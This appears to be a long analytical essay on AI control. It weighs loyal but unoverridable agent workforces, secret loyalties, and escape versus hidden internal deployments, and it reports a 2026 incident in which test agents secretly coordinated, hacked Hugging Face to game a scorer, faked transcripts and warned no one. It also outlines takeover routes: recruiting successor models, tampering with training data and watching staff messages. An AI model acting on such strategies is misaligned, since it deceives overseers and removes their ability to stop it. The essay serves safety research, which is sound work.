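Cotra's story and *AI 2027* both depend on a serious flaw going undetected for a long time. One could reply that companies keep finding flaws. OpenAI's monitor detected the September agent within 15 minutes, and the weak-to-strong researchers caught their agents cheating. A flaw that lasted through several generations of models would also have to escape several rounds of testing, each with new methods.

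This reply depends heavily on the tests staying good. Suppose a company has a 50% chance of detecting an inherited flaw in each generation. The chance that the flaw survives four generations undetected is then 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If each flawed generation instead helps design the tests for the next one and halves their chance of finding the flaw, that chance falls from 50% to 25%, 12.5% and then 6.25%. The flaw then survives all four generations about 31% of the time.

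These numbers are invented, but the disagreement is largely about which pattern is more realistic. If people keep the tests independent of the agents, every new model gives the company another chance to find the problem. If the agents increasingly run the tests, the company's best chance may have been with the first generation. The failure to identify Hacker-Opus suggests that the chance of detection can be low even before any agent interferes. But researchers had made that model misaligned on purpose, and accidental misalignment might be messier and easier to notice.

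In the more hopeful ending of *AI 2027*, the company gets out of the cycle by bringing in outside researchers, going back to older models it trusts more, and building new ones whose reasoning people can read. A real developer could do something similar only if it had kept an older model good enough to help and tests that its newer agents had never been able to change.

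## Whether a loyal AI workforce is still under control

Suppose the developer with 30,000 agents kept no older model and no independent tests, but its agents happen to have no hidden flaw. They are loyal in the sense that they do what the company's leaders want and change course when the leaders change their minds. But if they ever stopped being loyal, nobody at the company could follow what they were doing, stop them or redirect them.

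The leaders can therefore steer the agents only by asking. The agents are aligned, so if the company doesn't control them, alignment alone doesn't give people control.

### The case that nothing is missing

The simplest view is that the company has all the control it needs. People want control to get the results they want, and the company's leaders set goals that the agents reliably achieve. This seems to satisfy Chin and colleagues' definition. Because loyal agents don't go against the leaders, the leaders don't need an override.

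*A new control problem?* (Nyholm, 2022) recounts that when Elon Musk presented Tesla's planned humanoid robot in August 2021, he said it would be friendly, but also weak enough for a person to overpower and slow enough to run away from. Friendliness gives the robot's owner some control, because a friendly robot does what its owner wants. The developer's loyal agents are friendly in this sense, but nobody could overpower them.

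The simple view also has the awkward consequence that leaders could regain control just by changing their minds. Suppose the agents ignore a request for better safety tests and build a faster chatbot instead. If the leaders then decide that they prefer a faster chatbot, their goals are being met again, so they would be back in control. The philosopher Philip Pettit (2024), in *Republican Freedom in Choice, Person and Society*, recounts a similar objection from Isaiah Berlin. Berlin argued that if people are free as long as nothing blocks what they prefer, a prisoner could become free by learning to enjoy prison.

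To avoid this, someone who thinks the company is in control has to say that the agents would have acted differently if the leaders had wanted something different, and not just that the leaders are getting what they want.

### Tracking and tracing

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, built a theory of control on claims of this kind. Campaigners and governments debating autonomous weapons had widely agreed that people should keep "meaningful human control" over the use of force, but nobody had a detailed account of what it was. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven propose two conditions for it, which they call tracking and tracing. On their account, nobody has to direct every action, but having a person present isn't enough, since that person might press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on.

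A system meets the tracking condition if it responds to the relevant moral reasons of the people behind it and to the relevant facts about the world, and would still respond correctly if those reasons or facts were different. One example of a failure is a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from those of huskies. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolves had been photographed in snow, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

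An AI agent could also seem loyal only because its habits match what its leaders want. Suppose it runs careful safety tests because careful work earned high ratings in training. Its leaders also want careful tests, so nobody notices that it isn't acting out of loyalty. But if they needed a quick, rough test in an emergency, this agent might carry on with the slow one, while a loyal agent would switch.

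The developer's agents are loyal by assumption, so they respond to their leaders' reasons. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also require a system to be "demonstrably and verifiably" responsive, and nobody at this company can follow the agents well enough to verify that. Loyalty also doesn't guarantee that an agent gets the facts right. During the Falklands War, a British naval defense system classed an incoming Exocet missile as friendly because an ally used that type, although Argentina had fired it. A loyal agent could make a similar mistake, and the leaders would want an override for that too.

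Tracing requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it might have. That person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. For example, a drunk driver may be unable to drive safely at the time of a crash, but we can trace responsibility to the decision to drink before driving.

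Splitting this understanding between people doesn't work. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven imagine programmers who know a weapon's limits but think the commanders are responsible for its use, and commanders who accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. Similarly, the developer's engineers might know that nobody can stop the agents but leave the decision to its leaders, who go ahead because they assume the engineers could step in.

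If the leaders start the agents knowing there is no way to stop them, they are responsible in the same way as the drunk driver. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that tracing also requires people along the chain who are able and motivated to prevent bad outcomes, not only someone to blame, and nobody can do so once these agents are running. The loyal workforce therefore meets the main part of the tracking condition but not the requirement to verify it, and it meets the tracing condition only in the weak sense that somebody is to blame.

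### A kind master is still a master

The opposing view is that people control something only if they can override it, however well it treats them. The best-known argument of this kind comes from Pettit's work on freedom. Berlin had compared a free choice to a set of open doors. Pettit adds a doorkeeper who could close any of them at will. Even if the doorkeeper never closes one, people get through only because the doorkeeper lets them. Pettit calls this unused power "standby" control, and argues that it makes people unfree even when they are happy with what the doorkeeper allows.

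Pettit told Persuasion that the ancient Romans imagined a slave whose master was so gentle and gullible that the slave could do almost anything. They still considered the slave unfree, because the slave had a master.

In *Friendly AI will still be our master*, the philosopher Sparrow (2023) applies this argument to AI far more intelligent than people. He starts from a 1970 remark by Marvin Minsky, a founder of the field, that if we're lucky, computers might keep us as pets. Sparrow replies that pets are still pets even when their owners are kind. Even if a friendly AI never wanted to harm us, it would still be able to, so we would depend on its goodwill. Sparrow thinks we would be free only if the AI could not act against our interests, and he doubts that we could build such an AI. If we fixed its goals permanently, its idea of our interests might drift away from our own.

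This argument may not transfer to the developer, because a master has a will and it is debatable whether an AI agent has one in the relevant sense. If it doesn't, the leaders are more like people living below a dam that nobody can drain than slaves. The dam isn't their master, but they still don't control it. So an override matters for control even if Pettit's idea of domination doesn't apply to AI.

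A more serious worry is that the argument is too demanding. An airline passenger can't override the pilot, yet few passengers would say they had a master. But Pettit doesn't object to all power over others. In a passage that Sparrow quotes, Pettit allows that a government's decisions can be compatible with freedom if citizens can effectively contest them. Passengers are in a similar position, since airlines can dismiss pilots, regulators can ground them, and the pilot is on the same plane. On this reading, the leaders wouldn't need to be able to reverse every action themselves if somebody could effectively challenge what the agents do, but in the loyal workforce nobody can.

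How bad this is depends on what the leaders have lost. Bales (2024), in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, distinguishes three ways in which AI could disempower people:

| Form | What it means | Does the loyal workforce cause it? |
|---|---|---|
| Domination | AI has illegitimate power over people, whether or not it uses that power | Possibly, but only as an unused power |
| Incapacitation | People lose the ability to build good lives for themselves | No |
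| Disenfranchisement | Humanity loses its influence over how civilization develops | No, while the agents still follow people's wishes |

Power over others can be legitimate. Bales gives the example of a basketball coach who decides how the team trains and who plays where, with the players' consent and for their benefit. The developer's leaders also consented to the agents, but unlike players, who can usually leave a team they no longer trust, they can't withdraw. Unused domination is therefore the most plausible charge, and also the mildest, because everyone's life could go on as before.

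### Two firms with identical agents

Two hypothetical companies, Alder and Birch, have agents that behave identically, writing the same code and obeying the same requests. Alder can see what its agents are doing, shut them down, and go back to an older model. Birch gave up these abilities in January to save money. By December, both companies have had an excellent year.

If control means getting what you want, both companies are equally in control. If it requires the ability to override, only Alder is.

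Nyholm's account explains why people might disagree. He describes control as having several dimensions that come in degrees, including whether a thing follows our values or instructions, how well we understand it, whether we can monitor it, how precisely and easily we can intervene, and whether we can change or stop it. Birch's agents follow its values and instructions very well. Birch can also change or stop them by asking, but only because they are loyal. Alder has some control on all five dimensions.

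Nyholm also says that control can be more or less robust. A skilled driver stays in control in bad weather or when tired, while a poor driver may manage only on a clear day. Birch's control is not robust, because it depends entirely on the agents remaining loyal.

Suppose retraining has a 2% chance each year of making the agents disloyal, and Alder would stop disloyal agents in time in nine cases out of ten. The agents have an 82% chance of staying loyal for ten years, in which case the two companies' records would look the same. But the chance of at least one disaster over the ten years is about 18% for Birch and 2% for Alder.

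Birch lacks Alder's precautions, which can prevent damage. Someone might compare Birch to a careful driver without insurance, who is still in control of the car, but insurance only pays for damage after a crash. Birch is more like a driver whose brakes have failed on a road that happens to have been uphill so far. The driver may arrive on time, but we wouldn't say the car had been under control.

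The difference should also affect what the companies do, even in good years. Alder can try a new kind of agent for a month and withdraw it if the results are bad. Birch can't count on being able to withdraw it, so it has to be almost certain before it starts. If Birch's managers take the same risks as Alder's, they probably haven't understood this.

### What would show that the loyalty is real

The agents' loyalty has so far been an assumption. Birch's managers know only that their agents have behaved well, which would also be true if the agents were waiting for a better moment to disobey.

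Suppose the managers think their AI agents are equally likely to be loyal or only pretending to be. If loyal agents were certain to behave well for a year, and pretenders had a 95% chance of doing so, a year of good behavior would raise the managers' confidence that the agents are loyal only from 50% to 51%. They would learn more from an inspection that 90% of loyal agents and 30% of pretenders pass, since a pass would raise their confidence from 50% to 75%.

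*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) discusses how such an inspection might work for "secret loyalties", which someone builds into an AI so that it serves that person while appearing to serve everyone. Auditors could look for a secret loyalty by testing the AI on a very wide range of inputs, analyzing the activity inside the model, and examining its training data and training code. But the auditors might fail if their own AI tools were much weaker than the developer's, or if the company refused them access.

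Managers could also order agents to do things that disloyal ones would have reason to resist, such as handing their work to another model or accepting retraining. Managers would learn a lot from a refusal but less from obedience, because a disloyal agent that recognized the drill might go along with it. Managers could also test their inspectors by asking outsiders to build models with secret loyalties, much as Apollo proposes testing safety committees with planted cases. Standard tests failed to identify Hacker-Opus, which suggests that the inspectors might miss these models too.

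Birch would find most of this hard to do. It has nobody who can follow the agents well enough to inspect their work. It could order its agents to hand over their work, but if they refused, it would have discovered a disaster it couldn't do anything about. Alder could run the same drill and shut the agents down if they failed.

If Birch inspected its model thoroughly before January, it would still have some evidence that the agents were loyal. That evidence would become weaker each time the company retrained the agents or gave them an unfamiliar kind of work. So a company could have a loyal workforce that it can't override, but the longer this lasted, the less reason its managers would have to believe the agents were still loyal.

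### Whether more control is always better

An override can also do harm. Nyholm borrows an example from the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, in which a passenger on a highway tells a self-driving car to stop. If the car obeys immediately, it may cause a serious crash. Alder's managers could stop their agents halfway through an urgent security repair, or overrule a sound warning because it was inconvenient. Birch's managers could request the same things, and loyal agents might comply, so giving up the override doesn't protect a company from its own bad judgment.

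Nyholm argues more broadly that the value of control depends on who controls what. We often value self-control for its own sake, but we object when one adult tries to control another completely. He suggests that an organization's control over its AI can be a form of self-control, because the organization acts through the AI. On this view, Birch has a fault even in a year when nothing goes wrong, just as a person who drinks heavily has one even if they happen to get home safely.

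The same principle could also count against control. If an AI were a person, controlling it completely would be wrong, just as it is wrong to control a human being. Nyholm doubts that robots will become persons, but thinks that controlling one that looks and acts human could still be objectionable because of what that control represents. This creates a dilemma, since leaving such a robot uncontrolled may be unsafe. The objection to control is weaker in Alder's case, because its agents write code and have no human form, but it would be strong if they turned out to be persons.

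One reply to Nyholm is that hardly anyone wants complete control, even over machines, since dictating an AI's every step would save nobody any work. People want considerable control, which we often accept over other people too. A principal investigator checks that the research team is meeting the project's goals, and an employer checks that the staff are doing their jobs. Neither is acting like a tyrant unless they exceed the limits of their role, as an employer would by telling staff what to believe about God.

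If this reply is right, Alder can keep its override without dictating every action, and Nyholm's dilemma becomes less severe. But the comparison suggests that human employees are loyal only up to a point. Many would refuse to commit a crime for their boss, whereas whether an agent would refuse depends on its training.

### Loyal to whom

If a company's chief executive wants to release a model and its board wants to wait, the agents can't be loyal to both. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven deliberately leave open which humans' reasons a system has to track. They accept that a commander who knowingly uses a weapon for an unlawful attack may have meaningful control over it. By the same reasoning, a workforce that serves one executive could be under that person's control and nobody else's.

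Davidson and colleagues argue that a loyal AI workforce would remove an old check on power, which is that soldiers and officials sometimes refuse orders. In 1973, President Nixon's attorney general and deputy attorney general both left office rather than dismiss the prosecutor investigating Watergate. If AI agents did the work and obeyed one person, that person would no longer need anyone else's cooperation.

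AI systems can end up with secret loyalties without anyone planning it from the start. In one of Davidson and colleagues' scenarios, a company trains an AI to replace its senior engineers and follow any legal instruction. Some engineers also ask for ethical limits, but managers persuade the company that these would hurt productivity. If no law forbids it, an executive can later have the AI give the next generation of models a secret loyalty. Those models can then pass the loyalty on to their successors.

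In April 2025, Davidson and colleagues thought it would be very difficult to put a secret loyalty into a prominent AI system undetected, partly because doing so required so much technical work. Agents have since taken over a good deal of the technical work at the leading developers. An executive might therefore need fewer human accomplices, although the agents would still have to comply and the monitors would have to miss what they were doing.

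Stix and colleagues describe a more gradual route. An executive and a few trusted researchers get unrestricted access to their company's next AI system. They may start with harmless aims and come to use it for their own ends. In an ordinary company, such a scheme would need many people and leave written records, but here the AI could do most of the work. Outsiders might not notice either if the company improved its AI mainly through better software, because it wouldn't need to build the large new data centers that usually reveal such progress. Employees could also no longer stop the company by striking, since AI systems could keep it running.

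In this situation, "the company controls its agents" could be true of the executive and false of everyone else:

| Who | Can they direct the agents? | Can they see and stop them? |
|---|---|---|
| The executive | Yes | Perhaps |
| The board | Only through the executive | Only if it has its own access |
| Other staff | Only as far as the executive allows | Probably not |
| The public | No | Only through the government, if officials find out |

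Nyholm says that someone who has every dimension of control in full has maximum control. Other people may strongly object to one person having that much control over a powerful AI workforce. A company could instead divide the dimensions, so that the executive gives the agents their goals, independent auditors read the records, and the board can stop the work. Each would have less control than a single ruler, but none could use the agents for long without the others finding out. Nyholm warns that dividing control can also leave nobody with enough of it, especially in a badly run organization. For example, the auditors might find a problem that the board doesn't know it is supposed to act on.

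Stix and colleagues recommend limits on who may use the most capable internal systems, and a board to oversee their use. Davidson and colleagues also want security measures that work against senior executives, and agents that refuse to help anyone insert a secret loyalty. Such an agent would be less loyal to its executive, but others at the company would have more control. Refusing an order is much less dangerous than resisting a shutdown, because people can still switch off an agent that refuses. The executive could try to retrain the agent to be more obedient, so the company would need a rule that nobody can retrain it alone.

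The executive may also have less control than it seems. Davidson and colleagues point out that someone could seize power using AI that only pretends to be loyal, then later lose that power to the AI. An executive who had replaced the staff with agents would have nobody left to check the agents, and would be in the same position as Birch.

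## What changes when copies leave the developer's computers

Birch can't stop its agents, but they run in buildings with known addresses. If the agents became disloyal, officials could have the electricity company cut off the power. This would be drastic, and it wouldn't undo any harm the agents had already done, but it would stop them. If a copy escaped and ran on computers that Birch neither chose nor controlled, officials might not know which building's power to cut.

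### Why escape looks like the point of no return

As long as an AI's copies stay on its developer's computers, the developer can turn off the power, look up where each authorized copy should be running, and delete the weights. If the developer is unwilling, a court or government may be able to order it to act. When one safeguard fails, others can still work, such as shutting down the data centers after monitoring has failed.

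An escape could defeat all of these controls at once. The escaped copy uses somebody else's electricity and doesn't appear in the developer's records. It has its own set of weights, so it would keep running even if the developer deleted the originals. A judge could still order the developer to act, but the developer couldn't switch off the escaped copy.

The loss could also be permanent, because even one escaped copy that investigators miss can copy itself again. Suppose copies are running at 100 separate sites, and investigators have a 99% chance of finding the copies at each. The chance that they find them all is 0.99^100, or about 37%.

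Mistakes inside a company are usually easier to undo. If the developer with 30,000 agents finds a dangerous model that its weakened safety test missed, it can still retire that model, even a year late, unless the model has already escaped.

Escaped copies might also become harder to remove over time. In the Dwarkesh Podcast episode *Ajeya Cotra*, interviewer Dwarkesh Patel suggests that poorly secured computers would favor AIs that are good at surviving and spreading. Investigators would shut down the careless copies first, so the remaining ones would tend to be better at hiding.

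Escaped copies wouldn't be certain to survive. A leading model needs expensive chips that somebody has to pay for, and the copies' victims would complain. Suppose investigators shut down 90% of the copies each month, and the rest then multiply fivefold. The total halves every month, so 1,000 copies would fall to about one after ten months. If investigators shut down only 70% a month and the rest multiply at the same rate, the total grows by half each month and reaches nearly 58,000 in the same period. An escape could therefore be a temporary emergency or a permanent problem, depending on how quickly people respond.

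An escaped model also gets out of date unless it can train a better one. OpenAI expects many models from other developers, including some that anyone can download, to match the abilities of its July models soon. An escaped copy of a July model would then be less unusual, though it might do a lot of damage before then.

### How researchers came to test for self-replication

Researchers have tested AI models for the ability to escape since at least 2023. Before OpenAI released GPT-4 that March, ARC Evals, a team at the nonprofit Alignment Research Center, checked whether early versions could make money, set up copies of themselves and resist shutdown. The models were ineffective at this, although in one exercise GPT-4 claimed to have poor eyesight and got a human worker to solve a puzzle meant to block bots. Later that year, the team gave several agents 12 tasks related to acquiring resources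 and spreading, and the agents completed only the easiest tasks.

Self-replication seemed a useful warning sign because it required many skills at once, and some developers wrote such abilities into their safety policies.

METR, formerly ARC Evals, published a threat model called "rogue replication" in November 2024. In this scenario, a model gets out through theft, a leak or its own efforts. Its copies earn money, perhaps through online scams, and use it to pay for more computing power. METR found no decisive barrier to a large population of such agents. In 2025, the UK's AI Security Institute tested the steps of replication separately. The best models managed many of them but had trouble passing identity checks and keeping copies running reliably.

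More attention has since turned to what agents could do inside the company. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* describes a METR study of whether agents could already start rogue deployments there. The agents could have an ordinary motive, since training rewards them for appearing to solve whatever problem they are working on, and more computing power would help them do that. Pistillo and colleagues quote an assessment that internal agents plausibly have the "means, motive, and opportunity to start small rogue deployments".

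The older tests are less informative about agents of this kind. We learn little by testing whether an agent can rent a server if its developer has already given it one.

### Why staying inside can be worse

Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the story about Alex and Magma, thinks hidden copies inside an AI company are the most likely to lead to a takeover. In the interview with Patel, she imagines 100, 1,000 or perhaps 10,000 agents running there without anyone's knowledge. The company finishes a new model every few weeks, and the hidden agents could contact each one and recruit it, or tamper with its training data so that it was on their side from the start.

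In this scenario, the company would be paying to improve the group working against it. Escaped copies would have to find their own chips and train their own successors, or keep using an increasingly outdated model.

A small hidden group of agents might be hard to notice. If the developer with 30,000 agents had 100 more that it didn't know about, they would add about 0.3% to the total, which could easily pass for ordinary variation. Cotra also points out that agents inside a company could read employees' Slack messages to learn whether anyone had noticed them. An escaped copy would have to break back in before it could read those messages.

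An escape also involves events that someone could detect, such as a very large file leaving the network. A company can lose control of authorized copies gradually, without any such event.

Copies hidden on the developer's computers have one serious weakness, because the developer can destroy them once it finds them. They are safe only while nobody finds them or while the developer depends on them too heavily to switch them off.

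The table compares escaped copies with copies that have stayed inside but that people can no longer follow or steer.

| | Copies inside the company | Escaped copies |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power | Thousands of the best chips, paid for by the developer, or whatever share hidden copies can take unnoticed | Whatever they can rent, earn or steal |
| Access | The company's code, its safety tests and perhaps the training of the next model | Mostly what any outside hacker could reach |
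| Visibility | Full records, if somebody reads them and the agents haven't altered them | No records held by the developer, so people see mainly the effects, such as a victim's complaint |
| Reversibility | The company can switch the copies off, but their influence may survive in a successor | Somebody has to find the copies faster than they multiply |
| Legal remedy | Courts and officials know which company to sue or order | Officials can order a hosting company to act, if they find it and it is within their reach |

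Copies that stay on the developer's computers have more computing power and better access, so they could probably do more to shape future AI. Escaped copies are harder to remove and harder to reach through the law. It isn't clear which group would be easier to see.

The difference between the legal remedies for internal and escaped copies may grow. According to the Center for AI Safety's *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic*, the proposed Frontier Act would let the US government suspend even the internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A company could obey such an order, but an escaped copy would have no reason to.

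### What happened at Hugging Face

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 gives some evidence about both situations. OpenAI had started tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, with some of its usual safeguards turned off. The agents were supposed to work separately and without internet access. Some of the tasks seem to have been impossible. According to OpenAI's technical report, none of its models had ever solved 198 of the 898 tasks. These 198 tasks made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the incident.

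*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 of the agents then found ways to communicate and sent over 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face, mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so they could fool it. The attack gained them nothing because they already had a way to cheat, found within hours, which they wrongly believed the scorer would reject.

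Between July 11 and 13, agents ran their own commands on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. OpenAI (2026) credits Hugging Face with detecting and stopping the activity on its own systems. Hugging Face said in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on July 16, that it had reported the attack to law enforcement but didn't yet know which model was responsible.

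The next day, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. It did not know that its own agents were the attackers. On July 19, an alert led OpenAI's staff to agents that were breaking into other parts of the company's network. A day later, the staff connected these break-ins to the attack on Hugging Face.

By then the attack had mostly ended. Wijk and colleagues found that it wound down after many of the agents' runs stopped on July 12, but couldn't establish why they stopped. OpenAI then shut down the remaining tests and locked away the weights of the research model mainly responsible.

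OpenAI describes agents taking passwords, code and private data, but doesn't describe any model weights leaving the company. Outsiders haven't confirmed this. Wijk and colleagues studied the agents' behavior, but not the later break-in to OpenAI's own network.

The Center for AI Safety reports that Anthropic's models hacked into three organizations, and Pistillo and colleagues say the year's incidents involved all the leading AI companies.

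### What the incident shows about seeing and stopping

The developer's advantages did help OpenAI once it knew what was happening. It had the weights, could end the runs, and didn't have to search the internet for copies of the model. But its records of what was running had gaps. By July 23, staff had reported that everything using that family of models was shut down, but on July 29 the company found and shut down another version. If a company can overlook one of its own models while looking for it, it might also overlook a small hidden group.

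The agents had been active inside OpenAI for much longer than the attack lasted. They had been leaving messages for each other since May 12, and an internal team saw some of these later that month. On June 27, staff investigated an alert about the agents and decided they didn't need to stop the test. When OpenAI dealt with another security incident in early July, the people in charge still didn't understand how significant the messages were.

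Hugging Face, by contrast, detected and announced the attack within five days. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because breaking into a company's servers is much more conspicuous than leaving notes. Hugging Face also had a stronger reason to investigate, because it was the victim.

OpenAI already used AI to monitor the written reasoning of many of its agents, but it did not do so in these tests. OpenAI says its current monitors would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is encouraging, although OpenAI improved those monitors after it knew what to look for.

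The agents' own records weren't fully reliable either. In about 7% of the transcripts Wijk and colleagues examined, agents made it look as though they had run one command when they had run another. OpenAI says none of the tampering it observed affected the logs its monitors use. The false entries the outside investigators found were small, easily noticed experiments, but they were in the transcripts the investigators had to rely on.

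No agent seems to have warned a person. Some called the attack unethical and refused to join, but Cotra says the agents rarely considered telling anyone, and those that did decided against it. Among 1,200 human employees, we would expect at least one to report the attack.

The investigators also had far more material than they could read, so they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One model they used, GPT-5.6 Sol, had taken part in the attack. Platformer quotes the investigators as saying they hadn't noticed it lying in its analysis but weren't confident they would have noticed if it had.

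### Acting outside, copying itself and escaping control

The Center for AI Safety wrote in a headline that the models escaped, which is true in the everyday sense that they got out of the restricted environment OpenAI had put them in. But the model itself kept running on OpenAI's computers while the agents sent commands to Hugging Face's.

An AI can act outside its developer's network, run a copy of itself there, or get out of human control, and none of these implies the others.

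| Case | Does it act outside? | Does a copy of it run outside? | Is it out of human control? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents at Hugging Face | Yes | No, as far as anyone has reported | For several days in practice, because OpenAI didn't know about the attack |
| A criminal runs a stolen model and supervises it closely (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | No, the criminal controls it |
| Hidden copies in the developer's data center alter the next model (hypothetical) | No | No | Yes |
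| A copy smuggles out its weights and hides on rented servers (hypothetical) | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Cotra adds that an agent unable to get its own weights out might set up a publicly downloadable model on outside computers and instruct it to help the agents still inside. The original agent wouldn't have escaped, so a security team that watched only for the developer's weights leaving its computers would miss this.

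Whether the Hugging Face case counts as a loss of control depends on the definition. Pistillo and colleagues count the incidents of 2026 as the first real cases of bounded loss of control. But an earlier Apollo report set the threshold at about $1.4 billion of damage, and the Hugging Face attack seems very unlikely to have come close to that. The case also wouldn't meet the 2026 Safety Report's definition, because OpenAI regained control fairly easily once it knew what was happening. It fits Carlucci and colleagues' definition better, since people couldn't reliably halt the agents in time to protect Hugging Face.

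Cotra is more alarmed. In an essay quoted by Platformer, she writes that the incident feels more than halfway to a full AI takeover that would start with "taking over the AI company itself". She thinks agents will probably be able to maintain a hidden deployment inside a company within six months of the August report.

We have no agreed scale for how close we are to a takeover, so "more than halfway" is best read as a judgment about how many of the necessary elements were present. The agents cooperated on a large scale, broke into well-defended systems, and pursued aims that nobody had given them. But they were mostly trying to pass a test, and they paid little attention to people. Cotra herself says the agents that broke into OpenAI's network on July 19 were so conspicuous that the company shut them down very quickly.

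The agents that attacked Hugging Face also couldn't launch more agents. Cotra and her colleagues think the agents lacked the permissions during the period studied, and would probably have started a rogue deployment if they had found an easy way. This limit on what the agents could do inside OpenAI mattered more here than whether they could get their weights out.

### Which losses depend on escape

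A developer possesses every running copy of its AI until some escape. While all the copies remain on its computers, the developer might no longer understand them, be able to steer them or be willing to stop them, but someone with enough authority could still send people to switch off a limited number of machines. After an escape, there may be no one who knows how many copies exist, and no owner of the machines who will obey an order to shut them down.

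The other losses can come first, and they can make escape more likely. Agents that write a company's security software could leave a weakness in it, on purpose or by mistake. As an invented example, suppose a company has a 1% chance of an escape in a year when its staff can trust their monitors, and a 20% chance when they can't. If there is a 10% chance that they can't, the total chance is 0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 20%, or 2.9%. More than two thirds of that comes from the less likely case, in which staff can't trust their monitors. So even a company that worries only about escape should care a great deal about what happens on its own computers.

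If a developer loses control of agents on its own computers, they may also have no need to escape. Agents trying to pass their goals on to their successors would do better to stay where the developer trains those successors. If they were trying to avoid being shut down, they might not need to leave a developer that relied on them too heavily to stop them. Escape would be more attractive to a copy that expected its developer to find it, switch it off and delete its weights.
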